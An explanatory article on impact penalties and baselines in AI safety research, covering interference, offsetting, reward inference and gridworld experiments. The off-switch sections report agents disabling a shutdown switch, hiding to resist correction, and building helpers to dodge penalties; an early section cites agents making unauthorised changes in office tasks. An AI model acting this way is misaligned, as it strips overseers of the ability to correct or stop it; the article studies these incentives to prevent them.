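# Baselines and interference incentives in impact penalties and in agents that infer the reward

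## Side effects, baselines and inferred rewards

In AI safety research, a *side effect* is a change an artificial agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. One way to discourage side effects is to subtract an *impact penalty* from the agent's reward. The penalty grows as the world departs from a chosen comparison state, the *baseline*. Another way is to leave the agent uncertain about its reward, so that it holds a probability distribution over what people might want and updates it on evidence. A known problem with impact penalties is that an agent penalized for every departure from the baseline may stop people from changing the world, or undo the improvement its task was meant to achieve. Agents that infer the reward have no explicit baseline, and researchers disagree about whether they avoid this problem.

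### What a task reward leaves out

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption elsewhere. *Concrete Problems* also gives a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average. The state of a room or an office often already reflects what people like, so a random disturbance is more likely to make it worse than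 better.

Current systems still have this problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models as agents on 201 office tasks and counted the changes they made without authorisation. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the requested goal, so a test that checked only the goal would have missed the changes in those successful runs. Ambiguous instructions raised the rate, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks that contained a trap and no ambiguity.

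### The penalised reward

Most work on impact penalties models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some *state*, and the agent picks an *action*, which leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing, as if someone had switched the agent off for that step.

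Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward as

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward. The penalty compares s, the actual state the action has produced, with the baseline state s′. The *deviation measure* d expresses the difference between them as a number, and β sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

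A penalty can allow useful irreversible acts that a flat prohibition would rule out. Breaking eggs for an omelette is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a rule against irreversible acts would forbid both. Suppose instead that the agent loses 2 points for walking around the vase, gains 50 for the omelette, and loses 10 for breaking anything. It then spares the vase and cracks the eggs, but only because of the sizes of these numbers. If the shortcut were worth 20 points, the agent would break the vase too, since the formula doesn't distinguish intended breakage from accidental breakage.

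The designer chooses d and s′ separately. A simple deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get from the actual state back to the baseline; more elaborate ones ask how many other states, or how many other goals, have moved further out of reach. For the baseline there are three main candidates:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The *initial inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing since the start.
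- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

A penalty of this kind requires a choice of baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in their review *Low-impact agency* that saying an event had little impact means comparing the world with one in which the event did not happen, so the agent needs a "default world". That default need not be a good one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in the side-effects literature is a reference for measuring impact, not how well the agent has performed. A house on fire can be a proper baseline if it would have burned without the agent. Designers still have to decide which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three candidates before settling on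 the stepwise one.

### Sushi and a vase on a belt

The 2018 paper uses two toy environments to show the problems a badly chosen baseline can cause. Both are gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time.

The first is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action of the agent, and a hungry person at the end of the belt will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere in the room. It can get there by going left and then down, without touching the belt, or by passing through the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the task gives the agent no reason to prefer either. A penalty with the starting-state baseline can give it one. The dish was there at the start, and no action can bring it back once the person has eaten it. If the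 deviation measure counts lost possibilities, the agent does better by pushing the dish off the belt before the person can eat it.

An agent commits *interference* when, for reasons other than its task, it departs from the default course to prevent changes that people or nature would cause. Early posts on AI safety forums called this "clinginess". A clingy agent avoids breaking vases and also keeps everyone else from breaking them.

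In the other environment, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. This time the agent earns its 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to lift the vase off and then stay put. But the initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which nobody rescued the vase and it broke. The intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every remaining step. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it smash, and it still keeps the 50 points. Reversing its own earlier effects to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*. Experiments in the two environments produced both kinds of behaviour, though not under every deviation measure.

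People sometimes want offsetting. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should then close it. Interference has a similar complication. In both the sushi and vase worlds, the agent can take an object off a belt and so prevent what would otherwise happen to it. The physical act is much the same, but people want the agent to rescue the vase and leave the sushi alone. The definition of interference captures that difference only through the words "for reasons other than its task", and only as well as the task reward expresses people's wishes.

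### A formal test for interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the informal idea into a definition. It applies to any *auxiliary reward*, meaning whatever the designer adds to the task reward to discourage side effects; an impact penalty is the case in which the addition is negative. The test needs a default policy π′, such as always taking the no-op. Set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the auxiliary reward remains, and compute for each policy π the value

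W_π(s₀) = E[ r_aux(s₀) + γ r_aux(s₁) + γ² r_aux(s₂) + … ]

where s₀ is the initial state and the later states are those that π leads to. There is an interference incentive if some policy has a higher value than π′. The reasoning is that an agent with no task has no legitimate reason to leave the default course. If leaving it pays, the auxiliary reward must be what pays.

The paper includes a small case that one can work through by hand. There are two states. The default action leads from the first to the second, with no way back, and the only other action stays in the first. Think of the first state as "dish on the belt" and the second as "dish eaten". The auxiliary reward here pays the agent for being able to carry out a possible future task, which will be to reach the first state with probability F(0) or the second with probability F(1). An agent that stays put can still do either, although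 the second would take it one more step. An agent that follows the default can do only the second. After the first step, and leaving out a common factor, staying is worth F(0) + γF(1) and the default is worth F(1). Staying therefore wins whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the incentive to interfere disappears only if the second task is at least a hundred times as likely as the first. An agent that simply values keeping its options open nearly always prefers to save the sushi.

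The test does not detect offsetting. When the task reward is zero, an agent that does nothing matches the initial inaction baseline exactly and receives no penalty, so that baseline passes. Offsetting becomes a problem only after a real task has moved the agent away from the default. The result also depends on the policy π′. Krakovna and colleagues meant π′ to represent what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor useful, and they left how to choose it outside the scope of their work.

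### Inferring the reward

The other approach starts from the observation that the written reward was never the whole of what the designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent should read it as evidence. Their example is a robot whose designer, Alice, expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward that produces good driving on those two surfaces, and then the robot comes across lava. Her reward may happen to assign lava some value, but the value means nothing, because any other value would have led to the same behaviour in the places she had in mind. The agent can work this out with Bayes' rule:

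P(true reward | written reward, training world) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training world) × P(true reward)

The middle factor assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the world they are designing for. The last factor is the *prior*, the agent's distribution before it sees any evidence. The result is a *reward posterior*, which in Alice's case is fairly narrow for grass and very wide for lava.

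A posterior does not yet tell the agent what to do. *Expected-reward planning* picks the plan whose reward is highest on average over the posterior. *Risk-averse planning* looks at how each plan fares under unfavourable candidates, for instance the worst one:

- expected reward: choose the plan ξ that maximises the mean of R(ξ; w) over the candidate rewards w
- worst case: choose the plan ξ that maximises the minimum of R(ξ; w) over the candidate rewards w

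Suppose that a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, each with equal probability. The average is zero, so an expected-reward planner drives straight across if that is shorter. A worst-case planner assumes the value is −10 and goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning because planning by the average treats the average reward as certain, which discards the agent's uncertainty. A drawback of worst-case planning is that the candidate rewards can't be compared until a zero point is fixed.

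An *assistance game* gives the robot evidence about the reward throughout the interaction, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* provides it only once, when the designer writes a reward function. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines the game, a human and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human can see. The robot begins with a prior over θ and updates it each time the human acts. Because both receive the human's actual reward, the robot benefits from learning that reward and the human benefits from teaching the robot. The idea goes back at least to 2014, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave it its current form. For years researchers could solve only tiny examples. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein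 and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. When the assistant had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

Averaging also appears in these games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the robot acts alone and can learn nothing more, its best policy is the one that maximises reward for the mean θ. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two staples, so the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and ⅓, with a mean of ⅙. It can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the mean θ, these are worth 15, 75 and 50 points, so it makes 90 staples.

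These methods have no term for the distance from a baseline. In the sushi restaurant, a robot that has learned that the customer wants lunch would leave the dish alone for that reason, without having to model a world in which the robot is absent. It has no separate auxiliary reward to isolate, so the formal test for interference does not apply to it directly. But researchers have questioned since the beginning of this approach whether it removes the baseline. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent could be uncertain about its reward and have a prior that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, but they noted that someone would have to define the baseline from which to count changes. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues wrote that the choice of a risk-averse policy in *Inverse Reward Design* "roughly corresponds to the choice of baseline"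 in an impact penalty. Other methods infer preferences from the state in which the agent finds the world, so they bring back the starting state as evidence. Does an agent that infers the reward still depend on a baseline, now in its prior, its planning rule or its model of the past?

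## The case for an explicit baseline

Researchers who design impact penalties argue that an agent needs a baseline because it cannot tell from the state of the world alone who changed it. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave an example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). When a person eats a sandwich, every option that involved the sandwich disappears, just as it would if the agent had thrown the sandwich away. Without a baseline, a penalty for lost options penalizes the agent equally in both cases, so the agent does better by taking the sandwich away from the person. To tell the cases apart, the agent has to compare the actual world with one in which it did nothing. If the sandwich disappears in that world too, the agent is not the cause.

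### What happens by default

Krakovna and colleagues explained in 2020 that comparing outcomes with a baseline filters out bad things that can happen by default. The agent didn't cause these, so they are not its side effects. Krakovna added to her interview that an agent without this filter might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable.

The comparison with inaction is older than these penalties. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed it in 2017, with inaction starting from the initial state. They thought of inaction as a world where nobody had ever switched the AI on.

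One objection is that defaults differ in quality, so the agent should depart from a terrible default and be penalized for spoiling a good one. A reader raised this in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted under her forum name, Vika (2020). Krakovna replied that stating what *should* happen usually takes human input specific to each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Alexander Turner, who developed one of the main impact penalties, asked in the same thread how anyone would know what should happen.

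This is a strong argument where designers know little about what people want. Predicting what would happen without the agent is a factual problem, and a designer can work on it before knowing what people value. But the baseline only identifies who caused a change, not whether the change matters, and Krakovna conceded in the interview that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of human values. She cited an example of Armstrong's in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the bucket held ordinary water, but the spill is a real loss if it held something special. Comparing the outcome with inaction identifies the robot as the cause in both cases, so something else has to distinguish them. Even so, she saw an advantage in keeping a separate low-impact term in the reward, since people can inspect it on its own.

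### Three baselines in two worlds

The sushi and vase worlds show what each of the three baselines leads an agent to do.

**Starting state.** This baseline doesn't account for the passage of time. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that even the moving hands of a clock count as a departure from it. So does the customer's meal in the sushi restaurant, which is why the agent pushes the dish off the belt. The same preference for preserving whatever was there at the start works in the vase world, because the vase was intact then, the task is to save it, and the agent has no reason to let it break afterwards.

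Under the **initial inaction** baseline, the agent receives no penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it even if the agent had done nothing. But the actual world differs from the baseline for as long as the rescued vase stays intact, which leads the agent to offset its rescue.

Turner and colleagues introduced the **stepwise inaction** baseline to stop that behaviour. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with what would have followed from a single no-op. The sushi moves along the belt whether the agent walks or stands still, so again the agent incurs no penalty for the meal. It may be penalised for lifting the vase off the belt, but only once, when it earns the reward. From then on, the default is that the vase stays safely beside the belt, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there. Putting it back would be a new departure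 from the default.

Turner and colleagues also describe what each choice assumes about the world. The starting-state baseline assumes the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. Initial inaction assumes that the processes under way at the start would have led somewhere acceptable if left alone. Stepwise inaction allows for processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does, including people who see the rescued vase and plan around it.

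### Turning a difference into a number

The other half of a penalty is the deviation measure, and the simplest one asks how hard it would be to get from the actual state s back to the baseline s′. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[ γᵣ^N ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state four steps away has a reachability of about 0.96. With γᵣ = 1 the number of steps stops mattering, and R is simply the probability of ever getting there. The *unreachability* measure is

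d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

This formula explains the offsetting in the vase world. Suppose that the agent, with the rescued vase beside it, needs four steps to put the vase back and let it smash. Under discounting, the penalty for the intact vase is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 at every step, multiplied by the weight β. That is tiny compared with the reward of 50, but the agent has already collected the reward and keeps it whatever happens to the vase, so it has no competing incentive to leave the vase intact. Without discounting, R = 1 and the penalty is zero because the agent *could* still break the vase, so it has no incentive to offset.

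Unreachability has a serious weakness. Once the agent has done one thing it cannot reverse, the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 and stays there. Breaking a second vase, or a hundredth, costs nothing more. *Relative reachability* was designed to fix this by looking at every state, not only the baseline:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum adds up how much harder each of the |S| states x is to reach from the actual state s than from the baseline s′. Take a room with three vases, each intact or broken, and ignore everything else, including discounting. There are eight possible states, all reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes four of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. The unreachability penalty, measured against the room with every vase intact, is 1 in all three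 cases.

*Attainable utility* generalises the idea from states to goals. The designer supplies a set of n auxiliary reward functions, and V_r(s) is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from state s if r were its goal:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ_r | V_r(s′) − V_r(s) |

If every state has its own reward function, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, attainable utility amounts to relative reachability, except that it counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues apply it to actions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best return available under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and write ∅ for the no-op. Their agent receives

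R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The denominator keeps the penalty on a comparable scale whatever the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ has the same role as β. The method is called *attainable utility preservation*.

The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people want. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. For example, paint spilled on a factory floor interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hoped the method would keep an agent able to pursue the correct goal by keeping it able to pursue random ones.

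### Losses only, or all changes

Relative reachability, as first defined, counts only losses. It uses the *truncated difference*, max(d, 0), which ignores any state that has become easier to reach. Attainable utility uses the *absolute difference*, |d|, which also penalizes gains. Either function works with either measure.

Turner and colleagues give a reason to penalize an agent for becoming more capable, even though nobody minds if it gets better at the right task. Suppose people would switch the agent off if it did nothing. If it hides in the factory to avoid this, it keeps far more options than it would have had after shutdown. Hiding causes no loss compared with being off, so a loss-only penalty lets the agent resist correction without being penalized. A penalty based on the absolute difference also counts the options the agent kept, so it penalizes hiding.

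The absolute difference has drawbacks too. Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can discourage an agent from improving its surroundings, because a desirable change usually opens new possibilities. An agent can also evade it. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can sometimes avoid a penalty on *gaining* ability by building a helper that has the ability instead, because the penalty measures what the agent itself can do. Building a helper does not avoid a penalty on losing ability.

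### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

Comparing present states misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it smashes, the stepwise baseline also includes the smashed vase, so the agent receives no penalty.

An inaction rollout closes most of this gap. The agent simulates two futures in which it does nothing further, one from the actual state and one from the baseline, and compares them. In the first the vase travels to the end of the belt and breaks. In the second it stays where it was. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V in the deviation measure with a weighted average over the whole simulated future:

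RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s if the agent only takes no-ops. A loss that begins two steps after the action still counts for γ² of its full size, or 98% with γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the two futures at one chosen step, so it misses any difference that appears later.

An off switch shows why rollouts are needed. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is still running, γ = 0.996, and people will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The one-step comparison therefore penalizes escaping shutdown by only 1, whereas a comparison with being off would penalize it by 250. A rollout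 of a few no-ops reaches the shutdown and restores the large penalty. Rollouts do not handle every case of delayed harm, and Krakovna later stopped supporting the stepwise baseline for that reason.

### The 2019 experiments

In the 2019 version of *Penalizing side effects*, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure they could run. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it after every move. They paired each of the three baselines with eight deviation measures, which were variants of unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They ran the reachability measures both with discounting (γᵣ = 0.99) and without, but attainable utility only with discounting, because it did not converge reliably otherwise. For relative reachability and attainable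 utility, they used both truncated and absolute differences.

Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent explored less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, measured how well it did what the designer actually wanted. The team rescaled this score so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour, and averaged it over 20 random seeds. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest average score over the last 100 episodes.

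That procedure favours the penalties, because designers outside a simulation have no hidden score to tune against. The results therefore show each penalty at its best. The procedure also makes the failures more informative, since a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights did better.

In Sushi, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, because the penalty made them interfere with the dish consistently. The two routes to the goal are equally long, so even the smallest penalty weight determines which one the agent takes. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under all penalties.

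Unreachability with the starting-state baseline did not interfere, but only because the penalty had no influence on the agent's route. The agent can never restore the exact starting position, whatever it does with the dish, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 throughout. A summary post on the work, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, says this penalty avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

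In **Vase**, the unpenalised agent scored 0.98. Every penalty did well with the starting-state baseline and with stepwise inaction. With initial inaction, agents given discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability scored 0, the score for offsetting. Agents also offset under every penalty that used an absolute difference, discounted or not, because a rescued vase leaves open possibilities that the smashed one has closed. The undiscounted loss-only measures prevented offsetting because they don't penalise a reversible rescue. Under discounted attainable utility with truncation, the agent sometimes avoided offsetting, which the team attributed to convergence problems.

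**Box.** An agent without a penalty already behaves well in the first two worlds, so a third world tests whether a penalty helps. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route and push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side, where the agent can still move it. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. It scored 0 without a penalty, and also with the unreachability penalty under every baseline. Unreachability gives both routes the same maximum penalty, because both leave the agent on the far side of the box and unable to restore the starting position. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent scored close to 1 under every baseline, because a box in a corner rules out many more states than a box against a wall.

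The table gives the combinations that separate the measures. Its last column comes from a fourth world, which contains an off switch.

| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting state | Vase, initial inaction | Box, any baseline | Off switch, initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | leaves dish | offsets | traps box | leaves switch |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | leaves dish | keeps vase | traps box | leaves switch |
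| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | interferes | offsets | spares box | disables switch |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | interferes | offsets | spares box | leaves switch |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | interferes | keeps vase | spares box | disables switch |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | interferes | offsets | spares box | leaves switch |
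| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | interferes | mixed | spares box | disables switch |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | interferes | offsets | spares box | leaves switch |

Interference and offsetting come from the baseline, although some deviation measures can hide them. The trapped box comes from the deviation measure, and no choice of baseline prevents it. The summary post describes the deviation measure as a filter for the properties of the baseline. Across the sushi, vase and box worlds, the best results came from relative reachability and attainable utility, each with the stepwise inaction baseline, and from undiscounted, loss-only relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline.

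### The off switch

The off-switch world, which Turner and colleagues designed and Krakovna and colleagues later used, rules out more of the candidates. In it, people will end the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables a switch, so an agent that behaves well leaves the switch alone and gives up its reward.

With the initial inaction baseline, agents using the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch. In this baseline, the agent never acts, so the episode has ended and no state is reachable. Staying on can only add options, which a loss-only measure doesn't penalize, so the agent disables the switch to get the reward for the goal. Agents using the versions that count all changes left the switch alone. So did agents using unreachability, presumably because an agent that has disabled the switch can't get back to the state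 of being off.

None of the eight measures therefore passed all four tests with the initial inaction baseline. Only undiscounted, loss-only relative reachability led the agent both to keep the vase and to spare the box, but it also led the agent to escape shutdown.

The strength of this evidence depends on how shutdown is represented. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes another world in which interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode, and the difference between loss-only and absolute penalties did not appear there. Krakovna and colleagues also had no stepwise results for the off switch, because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment and the off-switch world is not deterministic. They referred readers to Turner and colleagues for those results.

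### Matching tests of attainable utility

Turner and colleagues ran a similar experiment from the other direction. They began with a complete penalty, attainable utility with stepwise inaction and absolute differences, and changed one component at a time. They used five worlds. In each the agent earns 1 for its task and takes a hidden deduction of 2 for a specified side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner
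- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

The pallet has the part of the sushi. It is something already on its way to a person, and the agent can block it.

The agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards and λ = 0.67. Most planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and used inaction rollouts of the same length. The "model-free" agent learned from experience alone and compared only single steps.

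| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, all changes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Same, with starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Same, with initial inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Same, counting losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
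| Same, model-free | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction, losses only | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The pattern closely matches the 2019 results. Changing the baseline to the starting state made the agent go out of its way to stop the pallet, and changing it to initial inaction made the agent smash the vase it had rescued. Counting only losses made it fail the off-switch test, and so did dropping the rollouts, as expected from the arithmetic of 250 against 249.

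Relative reachability failed two of the five tests here. Turner and colleagues attribute both failures to its baseline and to a difference measure that counts only losses, rather than to its use of reachability. They expected it to pass all five tests with their own baseline and difference measure. The comparison is therefore better evidence for using stepwise inaction with absolute differences than for choosing attainable utility over relative reachability.

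The two teams wrote their code separately, and the summary post calls the agreement encouraging. Their results differed in one case. With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna's agents left the off switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, while Turner's agent disabled it unless λ was above 1. But with λ that high, the agent never finishes a task by reaching the goal, because doing so ends the episode and with it every auxiliary reward, and the resulting penalty outweighs the reward of 1.

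### What hand-built worlds can and cannot show

A small world can prove that an incentive exists. If relative reachability with the starting-state baseline makes an agent take a customer's lunch when two routes differ only in their penalty, then the penalty creates that incentive, and a larger world won't remove it. Running the code also catches errors that reasoning misses. When Daniel Filan interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, he told her that he had gone back to an old blog post of his on test cases for impact measures and found that he had been wrong about what relative reachability would do in one of his examples.

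But design choices in each world affect the outcome. In the first version of the vase world, Krakovna said, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward again. The team stopped this by arranging the squares so that the agent can't catch up with the vase after putting it back. She called the fix "a bit of a hack" and had grown less enthusiastic about that test. The sushi world originally had no goal square, and the team added one because agents without any reward failed to converge. The sushi world also doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice to interfere, since both routes are equally long. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues made the interfering route longer, and an agent with an extra reward for possible future tasks, but no baseline, still took it every time.

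These worlds are also more predictable than a restaurant, because the customer always eats the sushi. Suppose instead that a customer comes in only one day in ten. On those days the agent should leave the dish to be eaten, and on the other days destroying it would be a side effect. An average over the two kinds of day gives the wrong comparison for both, so the agent needs to know what would have happened on this particular day. Krakovna proposed holding the simulator's random seed fixed, so that the same random events occur in the actual run and the baseline, but she admitted that it is unclear how this would carry over to the real world.

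The experimenters also supplied much that a deployed agent would have to find for itself. They gave their agent a no-op with harmless, well-defined consequences and a perfect model of those consequences. They described the world with a small set of states that differ only in ways people might care about. If the description included the position of every air molecule, almost no state would be reachable again, whatever the agent did. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable beyond gridworlds.

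There is also no dependable way to set β without the hidden score. In the interview, Krakovna suggests starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent begins to act. This works only if the range of weights at which the agent does its task and still avoids side effects is wide, because a designer who lowers the weight in large steps could miss a narrow one. Her team found a wide range in the box world, but she didn't know whether more complex environments have one.

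Later work has partly solved the problem of scale. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. With only one random auxiliary reward, the agent finished its task while avoiding many side effects. However, *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* examines three methods, including relative reachability, and finds that none meets all three of its requirements: guaranteeing safety, working in chaotic and only partly visible surroundings, and permitting a large impact when the situation calls for one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines its version of the attainable utility penalty with a designated baseline action and absolute differences, much as Turner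 and colleagues did in 2019.

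## The dispute between the two inaction baselines

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise inaction baseline because with it their agents left the sushi alone and did not undo their rescue of the vase. A year later, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial inaction baseline instead. Krakovna had changed her mind about offsetting, although no experiment had gone wrong in the meantime. She had previously treated offsetting as a fault, but now thought that an agent should sometimes do it.

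The change did not bring interference back. The 2020 method gives extra reward for a possible future task only if an imaginary reference agent could also complete it after doing nothing during the present task. Whichever of the two reaches the goal first has to wait for the other, so a future task that would take the agent n steps and the reference agent n′ steps is worth γ^max(n, n′). Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, no policy can earn more of this reward than doing nothing, and an agent without a task therefore has no incentive to leave the default course. Krakovna and colleagues proved this for deterministic environments. They also tested the method in the sushi world with a neural network that estimated the values. The agent interfered with the dish 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it.

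Both inaction baselines, then, let the customer eat. They differ over what the agent should do about its own earlier effects.

### The door

An agent has to go to the store. It must open the front door to get out, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Count only the vase, and suppose the agent loses 10 points whenever a vase is broken in the actual world but intact in the baseline. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the example from Krakovna and colleagues goes like this:

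1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing from then on, the wind would break the vase. Had it done nothing instead of opening the door, the vase would have survived. The agent loses 10 points.
2. The agent is now outside with the door open, and the default has changed: if it does nothing, the vase breaks. If it leaves the door open, the vase breaks just as it would have by default, so the agent loses nothing more.
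3. If it closes the door instead, the vase survives, but the agent doesn't get its 10 points back. A loss-only measure charges nothing for closing the door. A measure that counts all changes may charge another 10 points, because an intact vase now departs from the default.

The agent loses 10 points in total if it leaves the door open, and 10 or 20 if it closes the door. If closing the door also takes time, the agent leaves it open.

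The 10-point penalty at the first step doesn't produce good behaviour either. If the shopping is worth more than that, the agent goes out and the vase breaks. If it is worth less, the agent stays at home, although it could have gone out, shut the door and done no harm. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans attribute this kind of error to the inaction rollout, which assumes the agent does nothing after its current action and so ignores any later step it could take to prevent harm.

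The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left home, where the door is shut and the vase is intact. The agent loses 10 points at every step after the vase breaks if it leaves the door open, and none if it closes the door in time.

### The red light

In Krakovna's other example, which she posted as Vika in July 2020, an agent has to drive a car along a straight road from A to B and earns its reward on arrival. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. Partway along the road there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing.

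When the agent accelerates, the car in the rollout, left to itself, hits the pedestrian, so the agent incurs the penalty at once, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome. Driving on incurs no further penalty, but braking probably would, because it departs from the default. The initial inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one where the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has an incentive to stop, wait and accelerate again.

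Stuart Armstrong commented that the example shows a need for more knowledge of what things mean to people, since killing a pedestrian is bad and startling a pigeon off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed. She wanted the baseline to encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect, including startling a pigeon, and the deviation measure to distinguish the two cases, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than making a pigeon fly. This answers Armstrong's objection for this example, though not necessarily in general.

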